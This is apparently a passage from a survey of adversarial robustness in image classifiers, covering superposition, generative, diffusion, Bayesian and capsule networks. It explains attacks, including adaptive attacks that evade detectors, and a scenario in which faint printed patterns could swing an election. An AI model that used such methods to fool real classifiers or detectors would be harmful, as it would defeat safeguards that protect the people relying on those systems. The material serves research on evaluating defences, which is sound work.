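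They found a similar excess in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With 32 × 32 inputs, the ratio was about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat". With full-size inputs and a vision transformer as the image encoder, it exceeded 135,000 for both meaningful descriptions and a string of random letters. The threshold in these tests was an image-text similarity of 0.6. Photographs that match a simple description usually reach about 0.3, so the sampled regions exclude most ordinary photographs of cats.

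Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 in the most robust ones. For some classes with the lowest ratios, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer instead of noise. Adversarial training shrinks the regions, so architecture alone does not determine their size.

It is less clear that the high dimension causes adversarial examples. Strictly, a class region has all 3,072 dimensions in any continuous classifier, however robust, because a small enough change to any pixel leaves the probability above 0.9. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions. The low figure for natural images comes from photographs, and the high figure from samples that began as noise.

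The starting point also affects the measurement. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if every noise image needs only a small change to enter the region, the samples will still vary in nearly all of those directions. A high ratio may then only reflect the region's closeness to random images. The finding that high-dimensional regions are closer to noise is therefore weak support for the theory.

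Robustness can also rise a good deal before the participation ratio falls much. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, while its ratio was still 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs.

In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a randomly placed ellipsoid. The mean squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. The latter is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74. The model explains why large regions are closer, but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

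### Features that share dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for a shared cause inside the network. A network may use superposition, representing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Changing one feature then also changes the values the network computes for others, an effect called interference.

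Suppose an input has four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A network compresses them into two dimensions, where class 1 points right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. The score of class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score of class 2 is x₂ − x₄.

For the input (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker changes each number by 0.08, giving (0.82, 0.68, 0.18, 0.02). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.64 and class 2's rises to 0.66, so the network chooses class 2. Half of the change in the scores came from classes 3 and 4, which should have been irrelevant. With four dimensions, the network could have read each number separately, and the same attack would have failed.

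Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on small linear networks with such a bottleneck. They derived the best ℓ2 perturbation from the features' directions, and PGD found almost the same one, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Networks with similarly arranged features were vulnerable to the same perturbations.

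They then placed a bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". To test whether interference predicts such side effects, they compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the overlap between the class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

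The design explains part of the high correlation. The logits are linear functions of the bottleneck values, so with only two values, an attack has few ways to favour cars over trucks without also changing the logits of other classes. The correlation also describes the form of successful attacks, not how many succeed. The two networks are hard to compare because clean accuracy was 59% with two dimensions and 89% with ten.

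Without a bottleneck, the last layer had 384 dimensions for ten classes. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Common regularisation may therefore create interference, but when regularisation is weak, interference between the classes predicts little about the attacks. Interference between features in earlier layers might matter more. ImageNet networks also have fewer dimensions per class, since a ResNet-18 has to represent 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions.

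Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary. A linear classifier for two classes can be very vulnerable even though it has only one score and no features to pack together.

### Six classifiers on the same ballots

The ballot study compares a linear model, convolutional networks and transformers directly. Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles for each model. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under the attack that avoids zero gradients, first for models trained only on clear marks and then for models whose training data included borderline marks:

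| Model | Weights | Clear only, 8/255 | Clear only, 16/255 | With borderline, 8/255 | With borderline, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 2,001 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| SimpleCNN | 28,818 | 100 | 100 | 82.4 | 50 |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 13.7 | 0 | 100 | 49.5 |
| Twins (transformer) | 56.1 million | 82.8 | 28.2 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 56.7 million | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

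Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers are consistently more robust, and Mahmood and colleagues found no link between a model's complexity and its robustness. With only clear marks, the linear model and the smallest convolutional network did at least as well as every larger model. With borderline marks, a convolutional network and a transformer were among the best results at 8/255, and one of each was also among the worst. Changing the training data reversed the robustness ranking of VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

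Many of the values are near 50% because they average two very different error rates. At 16/255, all six models trained with borderline marks misread every empty bubble as marked, but four of them still recognised nearly all the marked ones. The average hides the failure on empty bubbles, which is the only kind of error available to the study's attacker, a dishonest printer who adds faint patterns to blank ballots.

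For such an attacker, a low success rate can be enough. Mahmood and colleagues consider a race in which one candidate leads the other by 41.5% to 39.5% and 12% of the ballots are blank. If the printer adds a pattern to the trailing candidate's bubble on every ballot and it fools the classifier 10% of the time, that candidate gains about 1.2 points from blank ballots. Some of the leader's ballots now seem to have two marks, and if 30% of those voters submit them anyway, the leader loses about 1.2 points. The trailing candidate then wins by about half a point, even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%.

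After printing and scanning, the patterns at 16/255 still fooled the linear model on every empty bubble, and CaiT was also very vulnerable. SimpleCNN and VGG-16, which had misread every empty bubble in the digital test, now read all of them correctly. But the attack did not account for the printer's noise or the denoiser that cleaned the scans, so an adaptive attack might fool these two networks as well.

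## Generative and Bayesian classifiers

A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, instead of only where the boundary between classes lies. It estimates p(x|y), the likelihood of an input x under class y, and turns it into a class probability with Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c).

If all digits are equally common, and an image is 1,000 times as likely under "3" as under "5" and negligibly likely under the rest, the classifier gives "3" a probability of 99.9%.

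A Bayesian classifier treats a model's weights as uncertain and averages the predictions of many weight settings that fit the training data. The models it averages are usually ordinary networks that map an image straight to a label, unlike generative classifiers. Researchers expected both kinds of classifier to resist attacks, but for different reasons.

### Why modelling each class might help

The case for generative classifiers starts from the conjecture that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, in regions where real inputs almost never occur. If the learned likelihoods are accurate there, an attacked image has a low likelihood under every class, and the system can reject it. An attacker could avoid rejection only by making the image likely under the wrong class, which should also make it look like that class to a person. A generative classifier also models every pixel, so evidence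 for the true class affects its likelihoods.

Generative classifiers can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Some attacked images may be as plausible as real ones. The model is trained only on real images, so its likelihoods may be wrong for other inputs. Even with perfect likelihoods, the model would only match the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is also vulnerable on some data.

### Analysis by synthesis

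Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier from ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector z, and a decoder G, which draws an image from z. To classify an image x, their model searches for the z that lets each decoder draw x best. Apart from constants, the score of class c is

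ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − (penalty for an unusual z) ],

and the highest score wins. They call the method analysis by synthesis (ABS).

ABS resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier that measures distances to all the images a decoder can generate instead of to stored images. Suppose the best reconstruction from the true class is 3 away from the image in ℓ2 and the best reconstruction from any other class is 6 away. A perturbation of length r can change each distance by at most r, so without the penalty no perturbation shorter than (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5 can change the label. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues computed a mean guaranteed distance of 0.69 on MNIST. This guarantee is slightly weaker than a proof because it assumes that the search always finds the best reconstruction.

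That search makes classification slow. For each of the ten digit classes, the model tries 8,000 random vectors and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so classifying one image takes 80,000 vectors and 500 gradient steps. The encoder could produce a z immediately, but ABS uses it only in training because it is a neural network that an attacker could fool.

Schott and colleagues attacked six models with estimated gradients, label-only attacks, transferred examples and an attack designed for ABS. Where a model had usable gradients, they followed those too. Each cell gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, then the accuracy at a fixed budget:

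| Model | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| The same with rounded pixels | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Madry's adversarially trained network | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

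ABS was clearly the most robust model in ℓ2, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell to 8%. The version with rounded pixels turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that was already black or white. Rounding alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so it probably explains much of the rounded ABS model's 77%. Rounding also nearly halved the ℓ2 change needed to fool ABS, probably because it turns a tiny change to a grey pixel near the threshold into a large one.

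The search leaves ABS without a simple gradient, so the attacks used to test it may be too weak. It is reassuring that the same set of attacks gave nearest neighbours a median ℓ2 distance of 1.5, close to the mean of 1.49 from the exact attack described earlier. However, the attack designed for ABS reached a median distance of 2.7, which is weaker than the 2.4 reached by a general attack with estimated gradients. An attack with full knowledge of the model should find smaller perturbations than the general attack, so the true median for ABS may be well below 2.3.

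Many of the adversarial images for ABS looked like something between two digits. Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and followed the gradient towards a chosen label. The ordinary and the adversarially trained networks became more than 90% confident in images that nobody would recognise, but ABS did not. The main obstacle was extending ABS to harder data, as a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of just 54%.

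### Likelihoods dominated by irrelevant detail

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) extended naive Bayes, a classical generative classifier, by using deep networks to model each class. They also proposed three ways to detect attacked inputs. Their classifiers were more robust than the ordinary deep ones they tested, and the detectors worked against many attacks of the time. But Li and colleagues had trouble training an accurate model on CIFAR-10, so they used a two-class problem derived from it instead.

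Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced the difficulty to the training objective. They used flow models, which turn an image into a simple random vector by reversible steps, so the likelihood can be computed exactly. Training maximises the likelihood of the images, which is equivalent to minimising the number of bits needed to store them. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or roughly 10,800 bits. Knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, about 0.03% of that. A model can therefore gain much more by modelling grass or sky slightly better than by using the label.

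The flow model classified 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained on likelihood alone, and 83% with an added classification loss. Even with the added loss, a wrong label barely changed the likelihood the model assigned to an image. A likelihood advantage of only about 20 bits gives the right class a probability of 99.999%, but likelihoods vary much more than this from one photograph to the next. A photograph of a cat paired with the label "dog" therefore doesn't stand out as unusual.

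Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier together with a detector that rejects unlikely images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.13, a gradient attack adapted to both succeeded on at most 6% of images. The label-only Boundary Attack succeeded on 100%, so testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the defence look strong.

The Boundary Attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It can also fool the detector only if the model assigns a high enough likelihood to every image along the way. Fetaya and colleagues tested whether such paths exist by blending pairs of images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the model gave the blends a slightly higher likelihood on average than real photographs. On MNIST, the detector accepted every blend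 for only 0.5% of pairs.

Fetaya and colleagues call their MNIST models robust, but their own results contradict this. A Boundary Attack that ignored the detector happened to find undetected adversarial examples for 43% of digits with one model and 36% with the other. The version adapted to the detector found none, because it could not cross the unlikely images between two digits to reach the adversarial examples on the far side.

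To test whether irrelevant detail made blends of two classes look plausible, they pasted MNIST digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier was still 98% accurate, since the digits were as easy to tell apart as before, but the images became much harder to model. The model now rated blends of two digits as plausible as real images, just as on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that irrelevant detail causes the plausible blends, but the comparison does not measure how easily an attacker can fool the new model.

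They also proved that a very accurate generative model can be easy to fool. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 surrounded by a thin shell reaching to radius 1.1 holds only 1/13,781 of their combined volume, because volume grows as the 100th power of the radius. In an example with numbers chosen to fit their construction, class 0 has 1% of its inputs in the ball and 99% in the shell, while class 1 has 0.1% in the ball and the rest much farther out.

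Suppose the model's only error for class 0 is that it spreads the inputs evenly over the ball and shell together. It then gives the inner ball a share of about 0.007% for class 0, less than the 0.1% for class 1, so it labels everything inside as class 1. Its clean accuracy is still 99.5%, because so few inputs lie there. But nearly half of all inputs are class 0 inputs in the shell, and an attacker can move any of them into the inner ball with a change of at most 0.1. The likelihood rises when the input enters the ball, so a detector based on likelihood would not flag it. A classifier that used the true likelihoods would not make this mistake, because they favour class 0 inside the ball.

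### A diffusion model as a classifier

Diffusion models describe photographs far better than the autoencoders in ABS. To train one, software adds random noise ε to an image x at many strengths t, giving

xₜ = √αₜ x + σₜ ε,

and a network learns to predict the noise from xₜ. The network can also take a class label y as a hint. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

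Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used such a network to classify. They add noise to the input, let the network predict that noise once for each possible label, and measure the average squared error L(x, y). A correct label should be the most helpful hint. The error also gives an approximate bound on the likelihood, so Bayes' rule becomes

p(y|x) = exp(−L(x, y)) / Σ_c exp(−L(x, c)).

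If the error is 10.0 with the label "cat" and 10.7 with "dog", "cat" is about twice as probable.

On CIFAR-10, this classifier scored 93.6% on clean images but only 35.9% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Chen and colleagues argue that a better diffusion model would close the gap, because an "optimal" one achieved 100% robust accuracy. However, their optimal model minimises its error on the test images as well as the training images. It works like a soft nearest-neighbour classifier that has stored every clean test image with its label, and an attacked image remains very close to its original. The 100% is therefore weak evidence of how a better model would perform on new images.

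Their full method first adjusts the input. It takes five steps that make the image more likely under the diffusion model without using a label, changing no pixel by more than 8/255, and only then classifies. Chen and colleagues compared it with the best adversarially trained networks on 512 test images. The last two rows show older generative classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
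|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial training for ℓ2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Adjustment, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| JEM (energy-based) | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| SBGC (score-based) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |

Each robust accuracy was measured on 512 images and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 4.8-point lead over adversarial training in ℓ∞ is suggestive but not large. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, the lead at 4/255 was 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network.

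The adjustment steps are difficult to attack properly. Computing their exact gradient takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could do it only with a single step. With five steps, their attack approximated the gradient by treating the adjustment as if it left the image unchanged. With one step, the exact gradient gave 69.5% and the approximation gave 69.9%, so the approximation seems sound there, but its errors could build up over five steps. They also found that repeated gradient estimates pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so random gradients are unlikely to explain the result.

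One result looks like a failed attack. Under an attack that bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly, the diffusion classifier's accuracy on 512 images was 93.55%, the same as its clean accuracy. The same attack reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks to about 5%.

Chen and colleagues also trained a similar network with the cross-entropy loss used for ordinary classifiers. Its clean accuracy was 82.5% and its robust accuracy was 0%. The network's design is therefore not enough to make it robust, and learning to predict noise seems to matter. The result is also reassuring about the attack, because it shows that the attack can break a network of this design.

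Certificates support part of the claim. A follow-up paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), proved that a diffusion classifier's class scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. A variant that classifies noisy copies of the image gives stronger guarantees. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was above 80% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5. But an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255, so these guarantees cannot confirm the 75.7% at 8/255.

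### Cleaning the image first

Diffusion models can also be used to defend a separate, ordinary classifier through purification. The diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it, to try to remove the attack too, before the classifier labels the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

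Later attacks reduced that figure considerably. DiffPure runs dozens of denoising steps, and according to *ADBM* (2024), its designers used a flawed approximation of the gradient through them to save memory. Chen and colleagues computed the exact gradient, averaged it over the randomness and measured 44.5%. *ADBM* argues that the later evaluations were still insufficient and that attacks on such defences need enough steps and random samples. In *Keep It Real*, 100 iterations of a full-gradient attack on a diffusion purifier reduced accuracy on 64 images from 100% to 14.1%, although some of the errors may come from the purifier's own randomness. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a way to reduce memory use by computing the gradient through the whole denoising chain one segment at a time.

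Chen and colleagues noticed that purification left some of the perturbation in the attacked image without turning it into an image of another class, and that the ordinary classifier was still sensitive to what remained. When they replaced that classifier with a diffusion classifier after DiffPure, robust accuracy rose from 53.5% to 69.9%.

The adjustment steps in Chen and colleagues' own method are also a form of purification, so its robust accuracy comes from both these steps and the diffusion classifier. The diffusion classifier depends much less on the steps' randomness than an ordinary classifier does. When each step used one random noise level, an ordinary classifier behind the steps had a robust accuracy of 71.7%, only 4 points below the full method. When they averaged over all noise levels, which makes the steps less random, the ordinary classifier fell to 2.3%, while a diffusion classifier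 behind the same steps kept 73.2%. They believe the extra randomness makes the ordinary classifier truly smoother, but it could also be keeping an attack that ignores the adjustment from finding the classifier's weakness.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a leaderboard of published defences, still rely on adversarial training. It criticises purification for its heavy computation and its vulnerability to adaptive attacks, but lists adversarial robustness among the advantages of generative classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) instead trains an ordinary classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training.

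### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a distribution over weights w before training. After seeing the data D, it gives each setting a posterior probability p(w|D), which is higher for settings that fit the data well and are plausible under the prior. Its prediction is the average

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples settings from the posterior slowly but accurately. Another approximation takes much less computation. It uses dropout, which switches off random neurons, and averages the predictions from several passes.

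Ideally, the networks agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every network assigns 50% to each of two classes, the difference is zero, because the predictions are identical even though the input is ambiguous. If half the networks assign 100% to one class and half assign 100% to the other, the difference is one bit. This difference measures epistemic uncertainty and plays the same role here as the variance of a Gaussian process.

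In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) count only confident errors as adversarial, such as those with a predicted probability above 90%. They require that no training input has two labels and that the model's output changes continuously with its input. They then impose two further conditions.

- Every network in the average labels each training input correctly with full certainty. It does the same for every transformation of that input that leaves the label unchanged, such as a small shift.
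- Around each of these inputs there is a ball in which the averaged prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, epistemic uncertainty is so high that no class reaches 90%.

The proof is that an input inside a ball gets the right label with high confidence and an input outside every ball gets no confident label, so the classifier never makes a confident error.

The second condition assumes most of what the theorem proves, and Gal and Smith say they have not shown that such a network exists. The balls may also be extremely small. A tiny perturbation could then push an image out of its ball and make the network uncertain, or even make it assign the wrong label with 89% confidence, which would still count as a successful attack when measuring robust accuracy. The first condition is equally demanding, because every valid input must be a transformation of some training input. For two concentric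 spheres, one per class, a network that treats all rotations alike needs only one example from each, but for photographs, nobody can list the transformations that turn one cat into every other cat.

The theorem also applies to classifiers that do not average over weights. Gal and Smith point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier can satisfy its conditions by rejecting distant inputs, but without built-in transformations it would reject most new inputs.

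The experiments compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on generated images of three digits. When the attacker could change each image by up to 0.2, the attack changed the ordinary network's label for 97% of images and the HMC network's label for 32%. Random noise of the same size changed 3% and 23%, respectively. The attack was therefore only slightly more effective than noise against the HMC network, but that network was also far less stable under noise than the ordinary one. The attack drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient, which made its direction noisy. Averaging gradients over many networks at each step might have raised the 32%.

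Dropout approximated Bayesian inference less well than HMC. Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the training data where the dropout network was certain and the HMC network was not, and they searched these holes for meaningless images that the dropout network classified confidently. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes but helped only a little against ordinary attacks, lowering their success rate from 91% to 79% at a perturbation budget of 0.175.

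### Do cancelled gradients mean robustness?

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone et al., 2020) makes a stronger claim, that the gradient of the loss averages to zero across the posterior, which leaves gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. The argument assumes that real inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, that there is unlimited training data, and that the networks are wide enough to fit it. Every network in the posterior then gives the right output everywhere on the surface, so the loss has no slope along it. The data don't constrain the slope in directions that leave the surface, so it depends on the prior. If the prior treats opposite slopes as equally likely, they cancel in the average. A longer follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), extends the argument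 to posteriors in which every individual network is vulnerable.

A two-feature example shows how averaging networks could produce real robustness. The sign of x₁ gives the label, and x₂ is always zero in the data, as in the tilted linear classifiers of Tanay and Griffin. Half the networks compute x₁ + 10x₂ and half compute x₁ − 10x₂. At the input (1, 0), changing x₂ by 0.1 brings any single network to its decision boundary. But the average score is x₁, so an attacker has to change x₁ by 1 to reach the boundary of the averaged classifier, which is ten times as large a change.

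If we subtract 200x₂² from every network's score, the networks still fit the data perfectly, because x₂ is zero there, and the slopes along x₂ still cancel at every real input. But the average score is now x₁ − 200x₂², which is −1 at the point (1, 0.1). An attacker starting at (1, 0) needs a change of only about 0.07, although the average score's gradient there has no x₂ component. The cancelled gradient reflected real robustness before the subtraction, but now it is gradient masking. The theorem concerns only the gradient at the data, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

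Practical networks also do not reach the limit. With 100 sampled networks in the first example, the slopes of +10 and −10 typically average about 1 in magnitude, not 0. PGD in ℓ∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a very small average gives it a direction, provided the average does not round to zero and the attacker does not draw new networks at every step.

Carbone and colleagues reported that two popular gradient attacks failed on Bayesian networks. Across thousands of networks, they also found that more accurate Bayesian networks were more robust to such attacks, while more accurate networks with ordinary training were less robust. Gradient masking could also explain the Bayesian results, because gradient attacks can fail on a network that isn't robust if its gradients are uninformative. To address this, the follow-up used attacks that do not need gradients and still reported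 robustness, but such attacks can be weak, as the Boundary Attack results for vision transformers showed.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found that networks trained with leading approximate methods and with HMC were all highly susceptible, even to relatively unsophisticated attacks. They also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed inherent robustness. Because the networks trained with HMC were also vulnerable, a crude approximation to the posterior cannot fully explain the vulnerability.

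Their results undercut the theorem's practical use but do not refute it, because it describes a limit that no real network reaches. If a gradient attack succeeds against a Bayesian network, the gradients have not cancelled enough to stop it, and the network was not otherwise robust to it.

Feng and colleagues also defeated systems that use Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. Gal and Smith's second condition requires high uncertainty everywhere outside the balls, so an attacker needs only one nearby point where the networks agree on the wrong label. Networks trained on the same data may well share such errors.

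## Capsule, spiking, binarized and other unusual networks

Capsule networks group neurons into vectors, spiking networks compute with timed pulses, and binarized networks restrict weights and activations to two values. In early tests, all three were harder to attack than ordinary networks. But each design contains a step that can make gradients uninformative, so these results could reflect real robustness, gradient masking or both.

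### Capsule networks

An ordinary neuron outputs one number. A capsule outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that some entity is present and whose direction describes properties such as its pose. Convolutional layers compute a set of primary capsules uᵢ, and learned matrices Wᵢⱼ turn each one into a vote for every class j:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.

The output capsule for class j is a weighted sum of the votes for that class, Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, with its length squashed below 1. The network predicts the class with the longest output capsule.

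Dynamic routing sets the weights cᵢⱼ iteratively. Each round raises the weight of votes that point the same way as the current output capsule. Suppose a primary capsule starts with a weight of 0.5 for each of two classes, "3" and "8". If its vote has an inner product of 1 with the output for "3" and 0 with the output for "8", its weight for "3" rises to 0.73 after one round and, if the inner products stay the same, to 0.88 after two. A class therefore needs many agreeing votes to win, which might seem harder to fake than a single high score.

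In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported that capsule networks resisted white-box attacks better than convolutional ones. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with networks whose clean accuracies differed by at most 0.25 points. Each cell gives the mean ℓ2 perturbation for the convolutional network, then for the capsule network:

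| Data | Carlini–Wagner, towards a random wrong label | DeepFool, towards any wrong label | Boundary Attack, towards any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 3.07 / 3.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 1.24 / 0.93 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.42 / 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 1.38 / 0.72 |

Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks are not more robust in general. Results from DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary, seem to contradict this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but the attack was failing on the capsule networks there. Reaching the easiest wrong label should never take a larger change than reaching a randomly chosen one, and DeepFool's distances break this rule on all three data sets for the capsule networks but not for the convolutional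 ones.

### Attacking the votes

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing was degrading the gradient. Their vote attack bypasses routing by averaging the votes for each class, squashing the average and running PGD on the resulting class scores. The attacker then gives the altered image to the complete network, including routing. Changing the votes also changes the routing weights, so the attack can succeed without computing a gradient through the routing.

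They compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network that used ResNet-18 layers to compute its primary capsules. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN, robust accuracy was:

| Data | ResNet-18 | Capsule network, output attack | Capsule network, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| SVHN | 0.1% | 34.8% | 8.1% |

The result depends on how the attack combines the votes. Squashing each vote before averaging gave 4.1% on CIFAR-10, about the same as before. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses gave 43.3%, because a few votes dominated the gradient. Testing only that version would have made the capsule network look far more robust than it is.

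Even the 4.8% is probably too high. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the ResNet-18 layers that both networks contain. If this test used the same budget and counted every image, the capsule network's robust accuracy is at most about 2.5%, and an attack that never used its gradients would have been more effective than one designed for it. Gu and colleagues expect stronger attacks to lower the figures, and they decline to call capsule networks more robust.

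### Detection by reconstruction

Capsule networks can also help detect attacks. During training, a second network learns to reconstruct the input from the output capsule of the correct class. At test time, it uses the capsule of the predicted class instead. If an attack makes the classifier label a 6 as a 1, the reconstruction tends to look like a 1 and differs from the input. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) flags an input when its ℓ2 distance from the reconstruction exceeds the 95th percentile for clean validation images, so it also flags about 5% of clean images.

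Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested the reconstruction-based detector on MNIST in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). PGD with a budget of 0.3 changed the capsule network's label for 99% of digits, but the detector caught every one. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 19% of digits, compared with 63% for a convolutional network that reconstructed the input from its whole last hidden layer.

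None of these attacks took the detector into account. Frosst and colleagues had already tried one that did, and Qin and colleagues developed it into a two-stage reconstructive attack. The attacker first changes the image to raise the classification loss, then changes it further to bring it closer to its reconstruction. The table gives the share of images that fooled both the classifier and the detector when the attacker accepted any wrong label. Both networks reconstruct from the part of the representation that belongs to the predicted class:

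| Data | Capsule network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The capsule network's advantage is large on MNIST and almost absent on SVHN. Gu and colleagues later combined the vote attack with the reconstructive attack, which in their tests raised the share of undetected errors from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

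Qin and colleagues reply that many successful images for the capsule network resemble the target class. In randomly chosen SVHN examples, an attack aimed at "0" often produced something that looked like a 0, which means the image was no longer an adversarial example. Asking people to label a sample of the undetected images would show how many of the 97.5% are real failures. The detector also relies on ℓ2 distance, which Qin and colleagues consider a poor measure of similarity for complex photographs. The background is of little use to a capsule for "dog", but the reconstruction has to reproduce it.

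### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron receives and sends pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. It keeps a running total V, the membrane potential:

V(t + 1) = λV(t) + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is 1 if input i spikes at time t and 0 otherwise. A leak factor λ below 1 makes older input fade. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops, for example to zero.

Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and the neuron receives a constant input of 0.30. V rises to 0.30, 0.57 and 0.81 before passing 1, so the neuron spikes every fourth step. An input of 0.31 gives the same spikes, and the derivative of the output at 0.30 is zero. But an input of 0.29 reaches only 0.997 at the fourth step, so the neuron spikes every fifth step and emits 20% fewer spikes.

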